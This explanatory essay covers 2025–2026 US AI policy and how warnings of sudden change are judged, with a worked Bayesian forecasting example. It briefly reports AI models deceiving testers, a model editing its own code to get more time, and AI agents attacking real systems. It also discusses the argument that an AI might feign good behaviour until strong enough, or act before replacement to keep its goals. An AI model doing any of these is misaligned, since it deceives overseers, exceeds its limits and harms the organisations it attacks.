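On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

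The companies accepted dates on 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
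| Adopt basic standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but a company could meet most of them without changing much. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and give that auditor little access, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. OpenAI had already presented its November pilot with outside evaluators as a way of fulfilling the accord. The last promise is especially weak because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor's published findings, or a company's decision to hold back a model because of them, would be much better evidence that the company had changed its conduct.

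### A break, or the old policy under a new name?

Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

Lawyers had disagreed in much the same way over the June order. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release, and a commentary on Mondaq called it a notable departure from earlier policy. The law firm Alston & Bird emphasised that the order kept the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any power to license models. Both readings are accurate, because the government had begun to ask for something new but had gained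 no new power to require it.

In June the government had asked for a chance to find dangerous hacking abilities before models were released. The September accord also asked companies to control their models during training, and to let outside auditors and independent directors check how well they did so.

The case for continuity is stronger, though. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing Trump said he would "never stifle" AI and promised not to support guardrails or other restrictions. He also praised the industry's "self-policing". *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) records that, in a separate order that day, he told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

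The accord also resembles a policy Trump had rejected. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies, four of which also signed the 2026 accord. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of those promises called for third-party oversight but did not say who would audit the technology. When Trump signed the June order, Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". But AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the 2023 promises were announced together with plans for an executive order. Biden signed that order 14 weeks later. The 2026 accord contains only a vague reference to future laws.

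The American changes show why the distinction matters. At least one abrupt change described here fell in six of the seven quarters from January 2025 to September 2026. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have warned every quarter that Washington was about to change some AI policy and been right 86% of the time, while a prediction each quarter that the federal government would not require AI companies to have their models tested would have been right all seven times. By that measure, the accord was not a break. It would become one if Congress wrote the four layers into law or the government punished a company for ignoring them.

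### Why are polls a poor guide to timing?

Americans were worried about AI long before the accord. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters wanted AI development to slow down and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. In May 2026, the day after Trump cancelled the signing, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI's risk to humanity, released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones, but four months later the government chose to let AI companies police themselves.

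Public concern was high both in quarters when policy changed and in quarters when it did not. A warning sign based on "most voters are worried" would always be present, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not help predict when a law will pass. The campaigners who commission polls may also word the questions in their own favour, but that is a smaller problem. Even a perfect poll would not show whether voters care enough about AI to change their vote.

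Polls may be more useful for spotting which proposals will fail. The ban on state AI laws was unpopular, and it lost 99 to 1 even though the White House and much of the industry wanted something like it. Divisions within a president's own party can also be informative. Days before the cancelled signing, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president sent him a letter urging him to make testing compulsory. He did not, but the letter helps explain why the issue came back within two weeks. Elections can create an opportunity to act on such opinions. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress even as the White House welcomed them.

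### Do incidents force governments to act?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that pushes an issue up the agenda. Mythos was one. It came eight weeks before the June order, and O'Brien and the Mondaq commentary both treat it as the trigger. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 came within months of the accord, and the signatories' promise to stop models breaking into other systems is hard to explain without those incidents.

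But an incident does not determine the direction of policy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. Over the next four weeks Trump signed two AI orders, one to promote the use of AI in scientific research and one to curb state regulation of AI. Mythos may have had more influence because it worried the Treasury and the banks, which had access to the president and their own systems to protect. This is only a guess from three cases, but it suggests watching which officials respond to an incident as well as how much news coverage it gets.

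Even when a focusing event led to action, the action was voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein fear that this will not last, and that after a major AI attack, a government with no settled process would write hasty and excessive rules. If they are right, the next response could be harsh even after a long run of mild ones.

### Drafts, appointments, lobbying and budgets

Leaked drafts have been good signs of policy changes a few weeks away. The order against state AI laws leaked three weeks before Trump signed it, and the European delay leaked nearly two weeks before the Commission proposed it. The May 2026 draft was less useful to the public because Politico published it only on 22 May, after the cancellation, and the order Trump then signed had a shorter review period than the draft. Leaks probably look more reliable than they are, because reporters tend to obtain drafts late in the process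 and few people remember abandoned drafts.

Appointments are a better guide to the direction of policy than to when it will change. When Trump chose Sacks as his AI adviser in December 2024, he signalled that he would oppose regulation. Sacks left in March 2026 but could still telephone the president, so his departure was a weaker sign of a turn towards regulation than it seemed. A change in which agencies are in charge may be more informative, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. The Commerce Department's CAISI had led the testing of models. The June order gave the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models need review, and in October the director of national intelligence took charge of the task force. Since both moves gave more power to security officials, future rules are more likely to concern hacking and weapons than jobs or discrimination.

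Lobbying seems to work best when one person decides. A few calls were enough to stop the May order, and Huang's meetings with Trump preceded the resumption of H20 sales, but the industry could not win over the Senate. Zuckerberg's actions in May and September were fairly consistent, because he helped to stop a government testing scheme and then wrote a pledge that left the companies in control. An observer who knew what the largest companies would accept could have guessed the accord's general form, though not its date. The calls and drafts are private, and the public usually learns of them too late to use them as warnings.

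Agency budgets give almost no notice of a presidential order, because Congress sets them about once a year. They are more useful for judging whether a government can carry out what it has announced. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough resources to review every model the companies might submit, and cutting the review period to 30 days gave its staff less time for each model.

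## Why are warnings discounted?

A warning changes a decision only if several steps succeed. Someone must notice the sign, believe it, persuade colleagues, reach a person with authority, and convince that person that acting is worthwhile. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of warnings lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if nobody is unusually careless.

### Signals and noise

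Roberta Wohlstetter studied the first of these steps in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941. That September, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report where in Pearl Harbor each ship lay, and the Americans had decoded the request by October. But Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the US west coast, and most of the intelligence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan attacked too, so the request was a less obvious clue then than it seems now. Wohlstetter called evidence of the coming event "signals" and everything else "noise". She concluded that the Americans had the relevant material but failed to anticipate the attack because they had too much irrelevant material.

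Earlier false alarms had also made the commanders cautious about reacting. In June 1940 Washington had put Hawaii on alert for a raid that never came. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer sank a submarine near the harbour entrance about an hour before the first bombs fell. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, waited for confirmation because he had received so many mistaken reports of submarines.

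Signals are much easier to tell from noise after the event. An analyst in November 1941 would have had to judge how much more likely the Honolulu request was if Japan planned to attack there than if it was tracking American ships everywhere. The request's unusual detail was some evidence of an attack, but probably not enough to outweigh all the evidence that pointed elsewhere.

### How old beliefs survive new evidence

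People interpret ambiguous evidence using what they already believe, as the CIA's analysts did when they took the Shah's restraint for a sign of calm. This is often reasonable, because one odd report should not convince anybody that something very unlikely is happening. People go wrong when they explain away each report separately and then forget it.

Suppose an analyst thinks a sudden change has a 10% chance of happening, then receives ten independent reports, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the change is coming than if not. The first report raises the probability only to 14%, so the analyst could fairly call it inconclusive. All ten together raise it to 87%, but an analyst who dismisses each one as it arrives will still be at 10% after the tenth.

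Gradual change causes a similar problem. If a company reviews its plans only when some measure rises by 50% in a month, a steady rise of 10% a month will never prompt a review, although the measure will more than triple in a year.

DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington, which shows how people can hold on to a belief, here that China could not keep up, despite public evidence against it. DeepSeek had released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, in late December. Officials could therefore have had about two months' notice before R1 came out on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

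Langan Riekhof and Lin call the surprise over DeepSeek a failure of imagination, because China watchers had not considered that engineers limited to weaker chips by US export controls might find another way to make progress. DeepSeek's engineers tailored their software to the hardware they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but largely dropped it as computing power got cheaper.

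This explanation is convincing, but it relies on hindsight. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not count the promising Chinese papers and patents that led nowhere, and an official told about all of them would have received many false alarms. R1 was also less of a break from earlier progress than the surprise at its release suggested. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that month that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend towards cheaper models. If he was right, Washington had misjudged who could keep up rather than how fast AI was improving.

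### Why organisations prefer agreement

Cynthia Grabo spent decades as a warning analyst for the US government and wrote a manual for her colleagues, *Anticipating Surprise*, which became public only in 2002. She insisted that analysts have not given a warning until a policymaker has understood it. She also distrusted majority opinion, because the few people who have studied all the evidence in detail often see a threat before their colleagues do.

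A joint report can hide the views of the few people who disagree. If four agencies put the chance of an attack at 10%, 10%, 20% and 70%, the median is 15%, and a report that all four can sign will probably describe an attack as unlikely. Readers would learn more from knowing that one agency strongly disagrees, and why.

Analysts also have personal reasons to go along with the majority. An analyst who warns of a war and correctly gives it a 20% chance will look wrong four times out of five. If all the analysts miss a war, each can say that nobody else saw it coming.

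Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend giving policymakers a permanent devil's advocate who would make them consider and prepare for events that seem improbable. The political scientist Richard Betts had already argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms wear off. He counted devil's advocacy and worst-case analysis among the solutions that either take more time than leaders have or create new problems.

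A devil's advocate who has to disagree every time gives listeners little reason to change their minds in any particular case, and analysts who always assume the worst will raise more false alarms. These are good objections to relying on a devil's advocate for warning. They are weaker objections to using one to prompt contingency planning, which Langan Riekhof and Lin consider the minimum benefit, because a plan can be useful even if nobody believes the forecast behind it.

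### What the recipient hears

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts examined cases from Pearl Harbor to the Arab-Israeli wars and concluded that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Believing a warning can require sacrifices, especially from a leader already committed to another policy. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They say the president and defence leaders largely failed to recognise each warning because they were pursuing other policies. "Unambiguous" may be too strong for Tet, whose timing surprised the analysts too.

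Christoph Meyer, who has studied warnings of conflict from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, puts more of the responsibility on the people who warn. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), he argues that many warnings are vague or heavily hedged, and that experts underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone. Experts rarely come across warnings in their own work, whereas ministers hear them constantly, usually with a request for money, and so learn to look for what the person warning stands to gain. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that some recipients may also suspect the sender only wants to avoid blame later.

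*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) explains that a warning can combine claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what to do about it. A recipient can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a senator might agree that AI will soon speed up its own development, and that this is dangerous, but think that slowing down would let China take the lead. More evidence about the speed of AI research would not change that senator's mind about slowing down.

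Meyer found that people whose warnings are listened to tend to have five advantages: decision-makers know them personally, they have a good record, they understand what the decision-makers care about, they share their general outlook, and they are willing to take professional risks. He also advises people giving warnings to recommend something the recipient can do at once, but a proposal that seems politically impossible can make the whole warning less credible. In early 2020, British officials at first did not study a lockdown in depth because they considered it inconceivable, but the country had one a few weeks later.

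Jacob Coxon had few of these advantages when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as a low-level employee who had worked there for four months, and whose warning had drawn 142 million views on X. Fortune (2026) noted that his warning had more effect than Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in 2024, or the July letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees. Timing explains this better than personal risk does. Coxon spoke after a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and although he took a visible risk by giving up his shares, Hinton had also left his job to speak freely. Coxon's case also shows that getting public attention depends on different things from gaining officials' trust, which Meyer studied.

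### A defence of discounting

Officials have good reasons to ignore many warnings. Most alarms about rare events are false even when the indicator is good, and responding to all of them would use up the money and attention that a real emergency needs. Intelligence agencies help to stop far more attacks than they miss, but their successes get less public attention, according to the introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College.

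Someone who judges warners by their record may still be too harsh, because a warning that helps prevent a disaster can look mistaken. Suppose an agency raises 100 alarms, 20 of them about real dangers, and people respond to every alarm and prevent half of the disasters. Ten disasters happen, so the agency seems to have been right 10% of the time, when it was actually right 20%. If people had prevented all 20 disasters, the agency would seem never to have been right.

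In May 1973 Israel called up some of its reserves because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and when no attack came he appeared to have been right. That October he again thought war unlikely, and Israel did not order a full mobilisation until the morning Egypt and Syria attacked. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had meant to attack in May. The May mobilisation may have been unnecessary or may have helped deter him, and the Israelis could not know which.

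People who issue warnings can misuse this argument by claiming credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. One check is to look at people who took few or no precautions. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting the "millennium bug", a fault in how older software stored dates, and little went wrong on New Year's Day. But countries such as Italy, which had done much less, also had few failures, so at least some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

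Another way to check a warning is to see what happens after the precautions end. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who considered the caution unreasonable at the time, writes that GPT-2 "caused exactly zero damage to anyone" (Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*). The delay cannot explain why no harm followed, since people could use the full model freely after its release, so the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. But Carlini adds that he was right for the wrong reasons, and the episode is poor evidence about later, much more capable models.

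*Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study prompted by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, describes how an agency that cares about its reputation has to balance getting people to respond properly today against keeping their trust for later warnings.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The evidence is mixed on the cry-wolf effect, the idea that false alarms make people ignore later ones. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false.

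*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. It estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher. This is a large effect, but it is indirect evidence that people discount warnings after false alarms, because the study had no data on whether people took shelter.

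A later survey, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), asked residents within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. Where a county's share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken some protective action were about 18% lower. Yet almost two-thirds of residents rated false alarms as very rare, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas, and their ratings did not track the actual rates. It is therefore hard to see how false alarms could have discouraged them from acting. Residents may have learned from false alarms without being aware of it, or the counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

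*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no cry-wolf effect among about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so, perhaps because cautious people follow warnings more closely and so notice more of the mistakes. After a false alarm, respondents reported more relief and gratitude but no more anger.

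This survey could easily have missed a weak effect because its data were noisy. The respondents' counties had each issued only about 13 warnings in five years, and on average 87 or 88% of them were false. With so few warnings, chance alone would make a county's share of false warnings vary by nine or ten percentage points, compared with a total variation of about 15.

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide who receives false alarms. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had people in the UK play a ten-season game in which they could pay for protection against extreme weather. One group received false alarms in 48% of the first nine seasons, and another in 13%. The group with more false alarms later paid less for protection when warned, but this cry-wolf effect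 was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. Players still paid more when the forecast probability of extreme weather was 85% than when it was 60%.

Stating a probability also seems to protect a forecaster's credibility. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

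False alarms can do more damage when they have no visible cause. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where a faulty siren wrongly announced eight times in four years that a dam had failed. The first alarm, in 2020, filled the roads with fleeing residents. Later the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. After a false tornado warning, people have usually seen a storm and can understand why the forecasters were worried, but Carnation's residents saw nothing that could explain the alarms.

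These findings suggest that a few honest mistakes need not ruin the credibility of AI warnings, especially if the people giving them state probabilities and explain their evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that restricts AI may lose much more than the half hour a household loses by sheltering from a tornado. Officials may also remember false alarms for longer than the public does. Meyer writes that many officials still remembered accusations that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009, and that this may have led them to underestimate Covid-19.

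### Are AI companies' warnings self-serving?

When an AI company warns that its technology is dangerous, sceptics may suspect that the warning is marketing, since a model that could threaten the world's computers must be very capable. Or they may suspect that the company wants regulation that it can afford to comply with but smaller rivals cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules to suit itself.

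The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can, and dramatic announcements bring publicity. Even the September 2026 calls for a slowdown could have been partly self-protective. Two days earlier, Axios reported that AI companies were in "full panic" over public hostility and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. A company with those fears might well prefer to propose its own limits before Congress imposed harsher ones.

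But some of the evidence does not fit this view. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 reserved its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups would not face them. AI stocks fell after the September statements, so the warnings cost investors money. Outside testing later supported Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model was a real advance in hacking. METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas a company trying to advertise its power would have had reason to exaggerate. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also had interests of his own.

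Motives affect how much a warning adds to the evidence, but they do not show whether the danger is real. Suppose a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if its next model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of danger should raise that estimate only to 11% after the warning. If an independent evaluator would warn in 60% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, its warning should raise the same 10% estimate to 40%. A sceptic who assumes the worst about companies' motives should therefore give their warnings little weight and look for other evidence, but should not treat a self-interested warning as evidence that there is no danger.

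### From alarming to routine

A model's behaviour can also stop seeming alarming because people get used to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, call one version of this *The Lemoine Effect*. They named it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for saying that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, and everyone else rightly dismisses it. The concern then sounds foolish, so it is hard to raise again once better models make it more serious.

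Yudkowsky and Soares list several incidents from 2023 to 2025. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the people testing them, and a model built by Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that none of these systems was capable of major harm. They say people used to expect such incidents to shock the world, but the response was "a collective shrug".

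When people dismiss warnings about AI, they often make the mistake of treating a false alarm about today's systems as a false alarm about AI in general. The claim that LaMDA was sentient, for example, was about one model, and rejecting it gives little evidence about what a far more capable system might be like.

Early alarms can also draw attention to a subject. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which warns that extreme rhetoric leads to rules that prevent useful innovation, credits the same Lemoine story with making the public realise how much language models had improved. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, METR published an investigation, company leaders called for slower development, and the White House obtained new promises, which suggests that people had not become completely used to misbehaving models. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that those models had attacked real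 systems, not just misbehaved in a laboratory, which fits their remark that only a much more blatant warning sign would have a major effect. Familiarity seems to have raised the level of harm needed to get a response.

### Would a "warning shot" be enough?

Some people hope that a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to alarm the world but not to destroy it, will persuade people whom arguments have not. Earlier writers on AI safety often thought such an incident unlikely, because a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Hopeful people reply that real models are very good at some things and poor at others, so one could overestimate its abilities and fail in public. Companies also replace their models often, so a model that wants to keep its goals has a reason to act before it is ready.

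A warning shot must meet several conditions to change policy. The table gives rough judgements of whether two events met them: the Covid-19 pandemic, as a warning about risky virus research, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026.

| Condition | Covid-19 | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| It comes early enough for people to act | Yes | Probably |
| Ordinary people feel the harm | Yes | Hardly |
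| It happens suddenly | Yes | Yes |
| It goes beyond what people expected | Yes, for most | For the public more than for safety researchers |
| People agree on the cause | No, researchers still dispute the origin | Yes, AI agents carried it out |
| It turns people against the risky activity | Partly, though opinion split along political lines | Partly: leaders asked for a slower pace, not a halt |
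| Somebody has a workable response ready | Yes, limits on the riskiest experiments | For outside evaluation, but not for limits on pace |

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid-19 to argue that even a huge shock may change little. They point out that research to make viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025, although nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. The example is weaker than it looks because people never agreed on the cause, but it does show that millions of deaths are not enough to bring change if people can still argue about what to blame.

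Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any warning shot would come from a weaker system. People might then fix the wrong problem. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could say the world needed better AI to defend itself. This matters less if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, because investigators can then learn from the early failures, as NASA did after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could do the same, because NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular parts of the spacecraft, whereas nobody can do this for an AI model.

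A shock can also change policy without hurting anyone. The Soviet satellite Sputnik did no damage in 1957, but within a year the United States had created the research agency now called DARPA. Sputnik made Americans want to compete harder, and DeepSeek's R1 model had a similar effect. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American companies to concentrate on winning.

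## How should someone watch for a break in AI development?

A warning is easy to explain away if nobody said beforehand what would count as one. Devlin and Jervis wanted the CIA's Iran analysts to write down what they did not expect to see. Anyone who plans around the present state of AI can do the same on one page, as long as they write it before the evidence arrives.

Suppose a leading AI company has promised to give outside testers 30 days with each new model before release, and a regulator relies on that promise. An analyst at the regulator has to judge whether the company will break the promise within six months.

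### Write down the belief and what would disprove it

On 1 January 2027 the analyst writes, "The company will still be keeping its 30-day promise on 30 September." This forecast would be wrong if the company deleted the promise, shortened the period, or released a leading model before the 30 days were up. Adding an exception would be a warning sign, since Anthropic widened an exception 16 months before it gave up its commitment to pause, but it would not count as dropping the promise. Without such definitions, people could still be arguing in October about whether the company had kept its promise.

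The analyst also sets a review date of 1 April. Only signs that appear before then count, and the forecast covers the following six months. A fixed date makes slow changes easier to notice.

Each sign also needs a threshold. In The Cipher Brief, former US intelligence analyst Bruce Pease listed three milestones that might foreshadow human-level reasoning in machines: telling a fact from an assertion, noticing that something expected is missing, and asking why. He set no test for them, so readers today could argue either that language models passed all three long ago or that they have passed none. The regulator's analyst might instead specify that a resignation counts only if the person led a safety team and publicly criticised the company.

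### Choose signs that tell the possibilities apart

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described his method for choosing evidence in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on intelligence analysis. He thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and then look for evidence that supports it. They usually find plenty, because much of the evidence also fits other answers. Heuer's method uses a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis.

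| Evidence | Company keeps the promise | Company drops it openly | Company keeps the wording but stops complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says safety comes first | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The policy gains an exception tied to rivals' conduct | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| The company renews its contract with the testers | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Testers complain that they had only ten days | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

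The analyst can delete the first row, because the chief executive would say the same thing in all three cases. The second row is evidence for an open change to the company's promise, since a company that meant to ignore the promise quietly would have little reason to amend it.

The third hypothesis is easy to overlook because the company would not publish anything that revealed it. Heuer warns against treating an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, American intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon, but India had good reason to hide its preparations. Before writing that there is "no evidence" that the company is breaking its promise, an analyst should ask whether an outsider could expect to see any.

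Heuer's way of ranking the hypotheses is less sound. He favours the one with the least evidence against it, and the version that intelligence agencies teach adds up only the contradictions. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it then ranks below one with almost no support and one mild point against it. Heuer also suggests a refinement that avoids this problem by putting in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one hypothesis's probability by another's for the same piece of evidence gives a likelihood ratio, which the analyst can use in Bayes' rule.

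### The example in numbers

The analyst needs a starting probability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had published safety frameworks since late 2023, which gives about 12 half-year periods for the two companies together. One of the 12 contains a clear case of a dropped commitment, Anthropic's in February 2026. That is about 8%, which the analyst rounds up to 10% to account for borderline cases.

The next table treats open and quiet abandonment as one outcome to keep the arithmetic simple. The resignation figures come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's record of sudden changes within the same quarter, so they may not hold for a six-month forecast. The other figures are invented.

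| Sign, if it appears by 1 April | Chance if the company will drop the promise | Chance if it will keep it | Likelihood ratio if the sign appears | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy gains an exception tied to rivals' conduct | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| The announced launch date leaves testers less than 30 days | 45% | 15% | 3 | 0.65 |
| The head of a safety team resigns with a public warning (shared source) | 40% | 16% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
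| A newspaper reports that staff doubt the promise (shared source) | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| The testers' contract lapses | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |

By 1 April the company has announced a launch date that is too early, the head of a safety team has resigned, and a newspaper has reported staff doubts. The policy has not changed and the testers still have their contract. The newspaper's only source is the person who resigned, so the analyst gives the article no weight. The odds are

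(10/90) × 3 × 2.5 × 0.63 × 0.78 ≈ 0.41,

which is a probability of 29%. If the analyst had counted the article as independent evidence, the answer would have been 51%. If they had ignored the two signs that did not appear, it would have been 45%.

Heuer also recommends checking how much a conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence. If the launch date was only a rumour and the real date leaves enough time, the estimate falls to 8%. Making a phone call to confirm the date would therefore be more useful than reading ten more articles about the resignation.

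The analyst records the 29% and the reasons for it, and scores the forecast on 30 September. A common method is to square the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. The score is 0.08 if the company keeps its promise (0.29²) and 0.50 if it does not (0.71²). One score proves very little, but if the analyst's average score over a few dozen similar questions is no better than that of someone who always answered 10%, the indicators are not helping.

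A fixed list can also lead people to dismiss a sign that is not on it. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli officers had an indicator model for a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. According to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), an officer consulted the model after hearing that SIM cards had come into use in Gaza, but the model's key indicator was something else. The analyst should leave room on the page for unexpected signs and mark the ones added later.

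### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Suppose a break has probability *p*, and a precaution costing *C* would avert a loss of *L*. Without the precaution, the average loss is *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The regulator is considering three precautions, each of which would avert a further part of the loss if the company dropped its promise.

| Precaution | Cost | Further loss it would avert | Worth taking above |
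|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a standby contract with another testing laboratory | $0.1 million | $2 million | 5% |
| Hire extra testers for six months | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
| Build a government test centre | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |

At 29%, the regulator should hire the testers but not build the test centre. It should have signed the standby contract in January, because the starting estimate of 10% was high enough to justify it. The alarm changes only the decision about the testers. The launch date is worth checking because at 8% the regulator should not hire them.

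The rule makes invented likelihood ratios less of a problem, because the regulator would make the same three decisions whether the true probability is 25% or 40%. The precautions must also be ready in time. Sharma's resignation came only 15 days before Anthropic's rewrite, so a regulator that needed three months to hire testers would have had to start on earlier and weaker evidence.

### Do these techniques improve judgement?

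The evidence on Heuer's method is discouraging. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the chances that a man belonged to each of four tribes, given how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Half had just trained in the method and had to use it. Their estimates were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the method helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 177% on average among those who used the method and 154% among the rest.

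The analysts who used the method were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. Simple arithmetic worked better, and the error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged all 50 sets. Some of that gain came from averaging itself, which also brought random guesses closer to the right answer.

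Heuer may also have overestimated the problem he wanted to solve. In another study, about two-thirds of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis without being told to.

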